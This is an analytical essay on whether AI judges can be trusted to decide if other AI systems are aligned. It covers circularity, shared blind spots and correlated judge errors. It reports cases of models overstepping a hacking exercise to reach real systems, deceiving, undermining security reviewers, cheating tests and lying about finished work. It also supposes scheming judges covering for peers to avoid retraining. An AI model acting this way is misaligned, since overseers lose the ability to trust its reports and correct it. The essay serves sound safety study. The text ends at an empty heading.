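# Can AI Systems Be Trusted to Judge Whether Other AI Systems Are Aligned?

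## The claim and the premises it rests on

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. An aligned system can still be incompetent, or serve a user with bad intentions. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives the examples of an aligned system too stupid to succeed at what its user wants, and one that runs a phishing campaign for a ruthless scammer.

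A system can also be very good at its work and still misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Whether those runs make Mythos 5 a misaligned model is a separate question, and the answer is an alignment verdict, meaning a judgment about whether an AI system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend. Decisions such as whether to release a model may rest on this verdict.

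OpenAI had to make such a decision in September 2026 about GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it planned to release the following month. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said Astra had done badly in alignment testing. It was more likely than its predecessors to deceive and to overstep its task. OpenAI dropped the release and confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

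If the tests had found no problems, OpenAI would have had to decide whether its model was aligned or had flaws the tests had missed. The dispute over AI judges is mostly about passes. A mistaken pass puts a misaligned model into public use, whereas a mistaken fail loses the developer some months and some customers.

Verdicts on alignment range from answers to narrow questions to broad judgments of risk. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrow question of whether leading models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases a broad verdict on eight claims, one of which is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that September, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe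 from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

An AI judge is an AI model whose assessment of another model's outputs, actions or character serves as evidence. The model being assessed is the judged model. The judge typically receives a transcript of what the judged model wrote and did, along with instructions on what to look for, and returns a score or a report. One such score measures evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be being tested. A model may state this recognition openly, or the recognition may show only in the network's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the scale, which runs from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the recognition to a concrete choice the model made. Among audit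 transcripts, 43% of those for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6 or higher. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the recognition changes the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell how far to discount good behaviour in tests.

### Why developers want to delegate the verdict

One reason is the volume of material. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for further cases after Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 years of full-time work. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as bad. An earlier,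 much smaller search by AI agents had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the omission only while gathering files to share with METR, an outside evaluation organisation.

The other reason is speed. The Anthropic researcher Joe Carlsmith worries in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* about a period in which AI systems do most of the work of making AI more capable while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce. According to an estimate in Transformer, about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic AI risk when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and about six times as many did by 2025. That is fast for a research field, but what these researchers have to check has grown far more.

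In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, made a proposal that much of the later debate starts from. He argued that researchers should aim for the alignment equivalent of what software developers call a minimal viable product, the simplest version that does the job. This would be an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. His main argument was that evaluating an idea is often easier than coming up with it, so people could pick the best of a hundred or a million AI-generated proposals. The system would not need access to the open internet or full alignment, so long as it sometimes produced something useful. Leike acknowledged that if people cannot recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help, the plan is in trouble, and so are proposals that people write themselves. An early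 commenter online welcomed help from weak AI systems but saw "tons of ways that delegating alignment can fail".

Leike proposed delegating research to AI systems while people still judged the results, but the research and the judging are hard to keep separate for long. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sketches how such a programme would run. Agent N, working with human researchers, gathers evidence on whether its successor, Agent N+1, is scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective while appearing to cooperate. If the estimated risk is low enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. People do a smaller share of the work in each round, so the verdict on the newest agent eventually comes largely from the agent before it.

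### Six premises

The case against leaving the verdict to an AI judge rests on six premises. Few critics commit themselves to all of them.

1. An alignment verdict needs a trustworthy judge.
2. Whether an AI judge is trustworthy depends on whether it is aligned, which is the very property under judgment.
3. Judge and judged model share causes of failure.
4. A pass is therefore weakest as evidence when the judged model is in fact misaligned.
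5. No other evaluation task has this structure.
6. No available AI judge differs enough from the judged model to escape the problem.

Premise 1 matters because developers cannot measure alignment directly. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can safely put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal activity and experiments on models built to misbehave, and someone has to judge how much the results reveal about the model in question. A comparison from Carlsmith shows why it matters who the judge is. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, the harder it is to check a judge's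 report line by line, the more trust in the report depends on what is known about the judge.

Premise 2 is the circularity worry, which Transformer describes as a chicken-and-egg problem. Alignment researchers told the publication that they knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to handle safety research independently, and of no consensus on what "good enough" would look like. The premise is weaker than it first appears. Trustworthiness also takes competence, which people can test in ordinary ways. The judge's alignment is also separate from that of the model it judges, so the problem is circular only if the two tend to be misaligned together. If people had good independent grounds for trusting the judge, they could avoid the circularity, but they would still need a starting point. In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe, that starting point is an Agent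 0, and the whole plan depends on that agent not scheming.

Premise 3 concerns faults that AI judges share. A model's lineage consists of its developer, its base model (the general-purpose network that later training refines), its training data, its architecture and its training methods. Two models that share much of their lineage may have picked up the same faults from it. For instance, agents trained against the same reward model, which scores their outputs, inherit its biases. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. Ten independent papers would make a strong case, but if all ten assume the same wrong theory of how AI agents behave, the evidence in all of them is undermined. Human reviewers share biases too, so the premise has to be that AI judges are more prone to shared faults, and the paper argues only that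 they may be.

Invented numbers can illustrate premise 4. Suppose a judge passes 95% of aligned models and 5% of misaligned ones, so that an aligned model is 19 times as likely to pass as a misaligned one. Now suppose some text in the shared training data produces a kind of misalignment that the judge, having learned from the same text, mistakes for normal behaviour. If the judge passes 95% of those models too, a pass provides no evidence against this kind of misalignment, and the judge's good record on other kinds doesn't reveal the problem. Evaluation awareness makes matters worse, because a model that recognises a test and behaves well produces a transcript with no sign of misalignment for any judge, human or AI, to detect.

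The step from premise 3 to premise 4 requires more than a general resemblance between the models. Two models can both be bad at arithmetic and still detect each other's deceptions. The shared cause has to produce both the misalignment in one model and the other model's failure to detect it. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens.

Premises 5 and 6 determine how broadly the conclusion applies. One reason Carlsmith gives for premise 5 is that researchers can try again after a failed training run, but may not get a second attempt after wrongly passing a dangerous model. If premise 5 is false, judging alignment is one of many hard evaluations, and the remedies that work for the others may work for it too. If premise 6 is false, a developer could answer the objection by using a competitor's AI as the judge.

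### Shared blind spots and shared motives

A judge might pass a misaligned model by mistake or on purpose. A shared blind spot is a mistake that the judge and the model it evaluates both make unintentionally, so the judge does not notice it. A shared motive is a goal or disposition that would lead the judge to pass a misaligned model knowingly.

Bowkis and colleagues think an AI agent might make a mistake that a human researcher probably would not: saving a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which reveals the test to the model taking it. If an AI judge of the same lineage has the same blind spot, it will see nothing odd in the file name when it reviews the set-up. The model then behaves well because it knows it is being tested, and it passes, even though neither the agent nor the judge meant to deceive anybody.

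The earlier example of the coding assistant inside a laboratory shows how a judge could have a motive to withhold what it finds. The assistant quietly weakens an experiment that might have led its developer to retrain it. The judge reads the transcript and understands what the assistant did, but reports nothing because it would also prefer that models like itself escape retraining. Carlsmith compares the two situations to code review, where a manager's checks may catch every innocent bug an employee makes and still miss the bugs the employee is trying to hide.

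Researchers can measure a judge's blind spots by giving it cases with known answers and counting what it misses. But a judge with a motive to deceive can do well on those cases if it recognises them as tests, then answer dishonestly when its verdict matters. Carlsmith adds that the track record of human evaluation in physics or biology is only partly reassuring, since those fields have not generally had to withstand deliberate sabotage.

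In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the day were scheming, but behaviour since then is less reassuring. Jackson reports that in AISI simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had stated were real. However, it undermined reviewers during its own attacks, which is quite different from covering for another model as a judge. The claim against AI judges may not depend on their having a motive for sabotage. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that even without deliberate sabotage, automated research could produce a convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessment.

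### Three strengths of "undelegable"

In its strongest form, the claim is that no AI judge, however it was built, could ever be trusted to decide whether another AI is aligned. This would require premises 3 and 6 to hold for every future pair of judge and judged model, so a single well-tested judge with a different enough lineage would refute it. The same reasoning would also permanently rule out most human judges, because people share biases with one another and have interests of their own. Jackson, for example, objects to OpenAI ruling on its own model precisely because the company has money at stake.

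A more moderate claim is that we cannot rely on AI judges' verdicts without an outside check, meaning evidence that holds whether or not the judge is aligned, such as a known answer, a formal proof or a physical result. Carlsmith is close to this view. He is most hopeful about automating the alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal methods, and he wants to do much of it first, partly to learn how far to trust AI systems with the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test whether people with AI help find them. But he also says that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Outside checks are easier to apply to the individual pieces of evidence than to the overall estimate.

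The weakest version of the claim concerns only today's models. Bowkis and colleagues come nearest to it. They think agents could in principle learn to do tasks that people cannot reliably grade, but they describe the two leading ways of teaching them as unsolved research problems. They also cite developers' own findings that, when given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Newer models have already replaced both, so anyone who holds this version has to check it again with every generation. It is still restrictive enough to matter to a developer planning a release next month, who can only use today's models as judges.

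## Arguments over whether alignment verdicts differ in kind

Two of the six premises can be tested by argument alone. Premise 2 is that an AI judge's trustworthiness depends on whether it is aligned, and premise 5 is that no other evaluation task has this structure. Alignment verdicts differ in kind from other evaluations if both premises hold in full, but only in degree if they hold in part.

### Checks that a bad judge would also pass

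Philosophers raised the circularity worry long before AI judges existed. Thomas Reid, an 18th-century Scottish philosopher, considered attempts to prove by reasoning that human reasoning is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* paraphrases his reply: one might as well find out whether a man is honest by asking him. His answer wouldn't settle the question, because a liar would also say yes.

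The philosopher William Alston named the problem in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). An argument that some source of belief is reliable is epistemically circular if its premises come from that same source. Suppose I want to show that my eyesight is reliable. I judge that there is a goldfinch outside the window, look again to check, and repeat this with other objects until I have a long record of correct beliefs. The argument is not logically circular, because its conclusion is not among its premises. But every entry in the record came from my eyesight, and I accepted each one only because I already relied on it.

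Alston is more lenient than Reid. He thinks that if eyesight is in fact reliable, and people may trust it without first proving that it is, then its track record justifies believing that it is reliable. But that record cannot rationally persuade anyone who already doubts eyesight, because they will reject the observations too. This limitation is serious for AI judges, because a developer publishes an alignment verdict partly to convince regulators, customers and its own staff, some of whom doubt the judge.

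A well-known example involves a driver called Roxanne, who has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge is accurate. Each day she reads the gauge, believes what it shows, and notes that it was right. After some days, her notes show a perfect record. Titelbaum, in *Tell me you love me* (2010), calls this a no-lose investigation, meaning one that can support a conclusion but has no chance of undermining it. He appeals to an old principle that an investigation cannot count for a claim unless it could have counted against it. A developer would repeat Roxanne's mistake by scoring an AI judge against labels that the same judge had written. No developer is likely to do this so crudely, but using labels written by a sibling of the judge comes close.

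Other checks rely on the judge's own output and can still fail. For example, a developer can show the judge the same transcript twice, with the instructions worded differently, and see whether the verdicts agree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman makes a similar point about eyesight, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If vision were unreliable at random, it would produce many inconsistent beliefs and people would notice. A systematic fault might never show up this way.

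Suppose a developer thinks its judge is 50% likely to be reliable, 25% likely to err at random, and 25% likely to have a consistent bias in favour of some kind of misaligned model. Suppose also that a reliable judge passes the consistency test 90% of the time, a random one 10%, and a consistently biased one 90%. If the judge passes, the probability that it is reliable rises from 50% to about 64%, and the probability that it errs at random falls below 4%. However, the probability of consistent bias, which is the fault that critics of AI judges have in mind, also rises, from 25% to about 32%.

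People can check an AI judge without relying on it, because it is not what Alston calls a basic source. Perception, memory and reasoning are plausibly basic, because any good argument for their reliability has to draw on them at some point. To test an AI judge, researchers can deliberately train a flaw into a model (planted misalignment) and see whether the judge finds it. Even where some circularity remains, it may be tolerable. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that if circularity always ruined an argument, nobody could argue well even for the reliability of a car. The paper contrasts such everyday cases with a crystal ball, which people already have good reason to distrust.

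Premise 2 therefore does not logically rule out trusting an AI judge. It becomes a stronger practical worry as fewer outside checks are available, because a judge whose work nobody can check by other means is close to being a basic source, but lacks the long record of use that perception has.

The programme in which each agent assesses its successor has a different weakness because it forms a chain instead of a circle. If each verdict independently has a 2% chance of wrongly passing a misaligned successor, the chance of at least one wrong pass in ten verdicts is about 18%. After the first wrong pass, a misaligned agent assesses the next one. Transformer compares the process to a game of telephone, in which an instruction to check work carefully could turn into an instruction to make work look carefully checked.

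### How honest agents could produce a false pass

Bowkis and colleagues give the most detailed argument that judging alignment is unusually hard. They focus on errors nobody has noticed, which lead a developer to deploy a misaligned model in good faith. Their argument does not depend on any agent scheming, and they set aside the case in which researchers know they have failed to align the next agent.

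The argument starts with a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether somebody has met them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria. Fuzziness is often harmless, since people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to say exactly how. It is harmful when human judgment on the task is systematically wrong. Physicists in the 19th century, for example, widely accepted without good evidence that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

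Alignment research contains many tasks of this kind because it has to use stand-in measures. Capabilities researchers can train a model, run a benchmark close to what they care about, and adjust. Alignment researchers have no agreed way to grade judgments about how much a stand-in measure reveals.

If people reward an agent for research they approve of, the agent learns to avoid the mistakes its reviewers catch, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones they miss. Agents also write far more than people can read closely, and might eventually use concepts people do not have. Human researchers want approval too, but Bowkis and colleagues think training optimises AI research for it more strongly.

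Combining findings can go wrong even if each one is correct within its stated uncertainty, because findings that share an assumption can all fail together. For example, many studies might assume that a model can't do gradient hacking, which means influencing its own training to protect its goals. If a new model learns to do it, all of those studies become unreliable at once. Asking an AI agent to pick out the few most important papers doesn't help much, because the developer then has to trust the agent's choice.

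In most sciences, trial and error eventually exposes mistakes like these. The last step of the argument is that alignment researchers cannot rely on this, because they may discover a mistake only by deploying a dangerous model.

Most of these steps apply well beyond alignment. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that research done by humans has the same kinds of error, and that forecasters and people who write safety cases for other technologies also have to combine correlated judgments. They suggest borrowing a method from safety engineering that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Psychologists also use stand-in measures and have trouble telling good findings from bad.

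The remaining difference is that alignment verdicts lack safe trial and error, though how far this is true depends on the model being judged. After Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its hacking exercise, Anthropic could still investigate and write a report. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, since they often state their intentions in their written reasoning. Wrongly judging a model aligned would be much harder to reverse if the model could evade shutdown or disable its overseers.

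Carlsmith also doubts that the lack of a direct trial is decisive. He agrees that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over the world by giving it the chance, but people often predict behaviour in situations they haven't observed. He can be confident that his acquaintance Bob won't stab him with a butcher's knife, even if he has never handed Bob one. This is a fair reply to the view that only a direct trial counts as evidence. It helps less with a new kind of AI system, because confidence about Bob draws on long experience of Bob and of other people.

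A cautious developer could also respond to unreliable AI research by giving it less weight. A thousand AI-written papers might then persuade the developer about as much as ten good papers by humans. The main downside would be wasted effort, with less risk of false confidence. But the developer has to know roughly how much to discount the research, and estimating that is another fuzzy task.

Both remedies that Bowkis and colleagues discuss run into the same difficulty. The first is to train agents on tasks that people can grade and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, for instance, but if those tests measure honesty badly, its predictions will be poor evidence of honesty. The second is to split a hard question into easier ones. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides, and a judge only has to settle the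 point that decides the dispute. Debate works better for a chain of deductions than for a safety assessment, which has to combine many uncertain and related findings.

### Judging safety methods by their results

Perhaps people could avoid following AI-written safety research at all. They could let an AI system invent its own methods for training safe models, then look at whether the resulting models behave well. Irving, Korbak and Hilton, in *Automation collapse*, argue that this saves less human work than it seems to. (Geoffrey Irving is also one of the paper's authors with Bowkis, so the two arguments are not fully independent.) They distinguish three levels of automation:

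1. People write the overall safety method, and AI systems fill in details, such as explaining what individual parts of a network do.
2. An AI system writes the method, and people check it by looking at test results from the models it produces.
3. An AI system writes the method, and people check the method and the reasoning behind it as well as the results.

They claim that level 2 reduces to level 1. Suppose the AI system hands over a model that has passed every test. Before relying on the result, people need a reason to think that an unsafe model would have failed. They could work out what the AI system did and why it should be safe, but that is level 3. Or they could argue that the whole arrangement of AI researcher, working environment and tests would catch an unsafe model. But then they have designed a safety method themselves, with AI-written details, and it needs the same scrutiny as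 any other human design. Irving, Korbak and Hilton want developers to write this argument down before the automated work begins.

More generally, a reader commenting on the piece argues that people who learn about a process only by watching what it produces, rather than by studying its design, still need an argument that what they saw is enough to show safety. The reader also raises a problem for level 3. If people accept a safety argument because an AI system persuaded them, they need a prior reason to think that arguments that persuade people this way are usually sound.

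*Automation collapse* leaves out a fourth level, at which people trust an AI system to know when it is right and do not check. A release decision based only on an AI judge's verdict belongs at this level. The argument does not rule out that such trust could be reasonable, but it shows that test results alone, however many, cannot justify it, and that someone other than the judge has to explain why the judge's passes are evidence of alignment. This is close to the moderate claim that AI verdicts need an outside check.

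Engineers who run crash tests and doctors who run clinical trials also need reasons to think their tests resemble real use. They can compare their tests with decades of accidents and illnesses, whereas alignment researchers have a few years of incidents involving models, most of which developers have since replaced.

### Where alignment falls among the sciences

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" domains, they check whether a precise measure has improved, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well run, whether a hypothesis fits the data, or whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, which includes much of philosophy and futurism, they can only think about the work and argue over it. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record in normal science but a fairly weak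 one in conceptual research, where disagreements tend to persist.

A domain's place in this scheme depends on which checks are available to people evaluating the work. Relativity required a great conceptual leap, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

Alignment work falls into all three groups. Researchers can measure how often a model cheats to get a higher score. They can run experiments, like the one in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways. They can also develop theories of what an agent is, or arguments about which threats matter most. Carlsmith thinks alignment researchers are better equipped for experiments than many other scientists, because they can inspect and alter a model's internals and repeat a test at computer speed. Neuroscientists, by comparison, have only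 limited access to a living brain.

A measurement does not always settle the question, though. Carlsmith cites a 2025 study in which researchers trained a model not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning. The training hid the model's cheating without removing it, so a judge who read only the reasoning would have seen an improvement.

A single alignment verdict can draw on all of these kinds of work. Whether a model broke into an outside system is a factual question that may be settled by checking logs. Finding out whether it would have done so without signs that it was being tested takes experiments. Whether its good behaviour today will last once it has much more power is, for now, a largely conceptual question. Carlsmith notes that some ideas about deceptive AI started as theory and became testable once models were capable enough. On his account, the part of an alignment verdict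 that resembles philosophy needs the most care when delegating.

AI developers already have strong commercial reasons to solve evaluation problems in biology, product design and business strategy, where good work is also hard to score. If judging alignment is a harder version of the same problem, rather than a different kind of problem, some of their solutions should carry over. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, but he warns that the solutions may arrive late, after developers have built systems that are more likely to scheme.

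### Mathematics, security and accounting

The table compares judging alignment with three older kinds of checking.

| Task | Known answers | Cost of a first error | Subject that tries to deceive | Judge who may have the defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading mathematics | Answer keys and, for formal proofs, computer checkers | Usually small | Occasional cheats | A grader may be bad at mathematics |
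| Reviewing code for security | Past and planted flaws | Anything from nothing to a major breach | Attackers, and sometimes the code's author | A review tool or reviewer may be compromised |
| Auditing accounts | Bank records and stock counts for many entries | Large financial losses | Managers who commit fraud | An auditor may also want a clean report |
| Judging alignment | Planted flaws | Small for a weak model, possibly irreversible for a powerful one | A scheming model | An AI judge may itself be misaligned |

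In mathematics, the most favourable case, a judge can be useful even if it shares a defect with those it judges. A grader who is bad at algebra may well make the same mistakes as the students, but the grader has no reason to hide this, and an answer key will quickly reveal it. For a formal proof, the checker can be a small computer program, so its motives are not a concern.

Security review is much closer to alignment. The reviewer is looking for flaws that somebody may have hidden on purpose, so finding none is weak evidence that there are none. The reviewer's tools may contain the flaw too. A programmer can alter a compiler, the program that turns source code into runnable software, so that it inserts a back door into everything it builds, including the next version of itself. A reviewer who reads only the source code will not find the back door. Security engineers deal with this without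 needing a perfectly trustworthy reviewer. They limit what any one component can do, keep separate records, and rebuild software with different tools to compare the results.

Auditing adds a problem of incentives. A company usually pays the firm that audits it, so the auditor may have reasons to be lenient even if its own books are in order. To counter this, auditors ask banks to confirm balances directly, and regulators restrict what else an audit firm may sell to its clients. These safeguards sometimes fail and investors lose a great deal of money, but the economy survives and the rules change afterwards. An AI developer could copy the safeguards, but it might not be able to change the rules after a sufficiently bad failure.

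All four features have occurred together in counter-espionage. In the late 1980s the FBI assigned its agent Robert Hanssen to study who might have betrayed its sources to Moscow. Hanssen was himself spying for Moscow. He was well placed to steer the investigation away from himself, and rereading his report would not have fixed that. The FBI arrested him in 2001, after buying a file about him from a Russian source. The file was an outside check because its value did not depend on Hanssen's honesty.

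Premise 5 is therefore too strong. Every feature of the alignment verdict also occurs elsewhere, and Hanssen's case had all of them. But the combination is rare, and the human cases offer some protections that AI judges may lack. Hanssen was one of thousands of FBI employees, whereas a developer may run a million copies of a single judge, and if the model has a hidden loyalty, every copy probably has it.

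### Whether the judge has to be aligned

Anyone who accepts the circularity worry might have to extend it to everything the judge does. In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013), Barnett imagines an island of knights, who answer every question correctly, knaves, who answer incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. A visitor, Raymond, asks a stranger whether he is a knight and believes him when he says yes. Most people see that this is a mistake. Barnett defends a qualified version of the claim that asking the stranger about himself is no different from asking him about anything else. Until Raymond has some reason to think the stranger is reliable, he should not take his word on any subject.

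If an AI judge may be scheming, people would be wrong to trust it on other subjects as well as alignment, since it could approve code with a back door or misreport the results of a drug trial. The circularity is therefore not unique to alignment. This is little comfort to a developer, who still cannot trust the judge's verdicts on alignment.

It also leaves out the judge's reasons for lying. Carlsmith points out that two tasks may be equally hard to automate with honest AI systems but not with schemers, which can choose what to sabotage. A judge that wants models like itself to avoid retraining has an obvious reason to misgrade an alignment test but no obvious reason to misgrade algebra. A spotless record in mathematics is therefore good evidence of the judge's competence but much weaker evidence that its alignment verdicts can be trusted.

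A more promising reply is that the judge's motives do not matter if people can check its evidence. Carlsmith gives the example of asking for the prime factors of a large number, which anyone can check by multiplying them together, whoever supplied them. He thinks developers could even get useful research out of scheming systems this way, provided they could check the work robustly and prevent the systems from doing harm. But he also thinks the idea should scare people, and that developers should look for another plan first.

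This reply applies better to failing verdicts than to passing ones. When a judge fails a model, it can usually point to evidence that a person can read, such as the passage where the model lied or the command that deleted a file. A pass means only that the judge found no such evidence, and the only direct way to confirm that is to search again. Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents missed a set of transcripts, and the search results alone did not reveal the gap.

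Even a failing verdict can mislead. Researchers sometimes test a model with a honeypot, a staged situation that tempts it to misbehave. *Automation collapse* describes how an automated researcher might reword a harmless request many times until one version happens to trigger bad behaviour. A person who saw that ordinary-looking prompt and the alarming answer might conclude that the model has bad intentions, even though the prompt might almost never occur in real use. To reject the evidence, the person would have to know how the automated researcher had found the prompt.

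Developers can make it easier to check a judge's verdict that a system is aligned. They can plant cases with known flaws among the real ones and count how many the judge finds, or require the judge to record which situations it did and didn't test. These checks can reveal a lazy or incomplete search, but they don't show that the tests measured the right thing, and a scheming judge may still recognise the planted cases.

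Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI alignment, thinks people will not be able to do this checking. In a remark Carlsmith quotes, he says people spent ten years unable to tell whether he or the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was right, though he considered both honest. People would now have to verify alignment work from AI systems, which he calls "Aliens who are possibly lying."

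This is a strong objection to accepting an AI system's safety argument just because it sounds convincing. It is a weaker objection to relying on experiments, because Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed largely about systems that did not exist yet, and many claims about an existing model can be tested without settling that dispute. The objection also applies to human judges. If human readers cannot tell which of two honest experts is right, having a human give the verdict does not make it correct.

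Jan Leike, whose 2022 proposal started much of this debate, now leads an alignment team at Anthropic and is still optimistic. According to Transformer, he has said frontier models become more aligned with every iteration. He does not think researchers are ready to align systems smarter than themselves, but he hopes for a "much easier" intermediate step, a model that matches human alignment researchers and that they trust more than themselves to do the work well. In January 2026 he conceded that the field was still working "on easy mode", because its models were not really superhuman.

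Leike's case depends on a trend that has not been steady, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was more likely to deceive than its predecessors. It is also unclear what the trend measures. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that good behaviour in a chatbot or a limited assistant is very little evidence about a more capable system working independently. Still, Leike's intermediate step does not require solving the whole problem at once. If the first judges are no more capable than the people who check them, those people can learn where the judges go wrong before having to rely on them more heavily. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest later, once the checking has become too hard for people.

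### Who decides what counts as aligned

An alignment verdict involves two easily confused tasks, specifying what counts as misalignment and testing whether a model shows it. In the AISI hacking exercise, a judge could use logs to test whether the model reached systems outside the simulation. The institute had left internet access on, so whether reaching those systems was a violation depends on what the exercise permitted and what the model should have inferred. If the instructions were unclear, the failure may lie partly in the specification.

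Testing a model against a standard is easier to delegate to an AI judge than setting the standard, because people can check the judge's answers against what they have already decided. But no standard covers every case. For example, a rule that a model must stay within its task does not settle whether it may read a neighbouring file to fix a bug. The judge has to decide such cases itself, and if developers train later models on its decisions, those decisions become part of the standard.

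People give discretion to officials and judges even though they cannot check every decision. They might extend it to an AI judge that handled unusual cases predictably and accepted correction when it was wrong. But people can only correct errors they can see, and evaluation awareness makes errors harder to see. A judge that recognizes tests and behaves differently in them could look predictable and correctable without being either.

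Another argument against delegating the specification concerns authority rather than error. Even an AI judge that shared no blind spots with other models and had no motive to deceive might not have the authority to decide what AI systems should be like. A pollster who could predict every election perfectly would still have no right to appoint the government. Similarly, people might insist on setting the standard for alignment, and on deciding whether to release a powerful model, because they have to live with the result.

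The definition of alignment gives this argument some support, because the standard is what developers and users intend. An AI judge may be better than a person at working out those intentions. But if the judge starts to revise the standard based on its own views, and developers train new models to meet the new standard, those models will be aligned with the judge's intentions instead.

The argument from authority is independent of premises 3 and 6. Neither a judge of a different lineage nor perfect scores on every test with known answers would answer it. It is also narrower than the argument from shared failures. It allows AI systems to do all the testing and even draft the standard, provided people adopt the standard and make the decision. It doesn't specify which people should do this, and a developer, its customers, a government and the public may want different things from the same model.

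Formal authority may also give people little real control if they cannot follow what they are approving. Bowkis and colleagues describe a late stage of automation in which human researchers resemble a funding body reviewing the results of a grant, while the safety assessments increasingly use concepts unfamiliar to them. People would still sign the release decision, but they would have to take the assessment behind it on trust. Carlsmith worries a little that delegation could weaken human understanding and control even if the AI systems behave broadly as intended. He thinks the safety benefits would probably outweigh that loss, but somebody who puts more weight on human authority could reasonably disagree.

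## What probability theory and software engineering say about independent checkers

Premise 3 is that a judge and the model it judges share causes of failure, and premise 6 is that no available judge shares few enough of them. A developer worried about this overlap might add more judges, hoping that one will catch what another misses. How much that helps depends on how often the judges miss the same things. Statisticians and software engineers were studying this question long before AI judges existed.

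### When two judges accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term false agreement for the event that two judges both accept something false. For an alignment verdict, the false claim would be that a misaligned model is aligned. Three numbers determine how often false agreement happens:

FA = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

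Here p1 and p2 are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the share both would accept if their errors were independent. The second is the additional share both accept because they tend to err on the same claims.

Take two judges who each miss 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, ρ is zero and 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of false claims get past both. At ρ = 0.26, the second term adds 0.26 × 0.16, for a total of 8.2%. At ρ = 0.36, the total is 9.8%. These correlations are realistic. In one of their tests, Gorbett and colleagues measured 0.26 between models of different families and 0.36 within families.

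The same figures look worse to a developer who relies on the second judge as a backup. Once the first judge has accepted a false claim, an independent second judge would catch it 80% of the time. A correlated one would catch it 59% of the time at ρ = 0.26 and only 51% at ρ = 0.36.

The formula also shows that a second judge from another developer is better than a sibling model only if it is accurate enough. Suppose a laboratory's judge misses 20% of false claims. The laboratory can pair it with a sibling that also misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, or with a competitor's model that misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.26. The siblings would both accept a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the pair that includes the competitor's model.

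How often two judges make the same mistake depends on how correlated their errors are, as well as on each judge's error rate. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, one judge errs on 10% of false claims and the other on 5%. If they err independently, they make the same mistake on 0.5% of those claims. If the worse judge repeats every mistake the better one makes, the figure is 5%. In this example, both judges look at a fixed set of claims. Gorbett and colleagues think errors may correlate more strongly when one model judges what another has written, which is the usual situation in an alignment assessment.

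### How many judges a panel is worth

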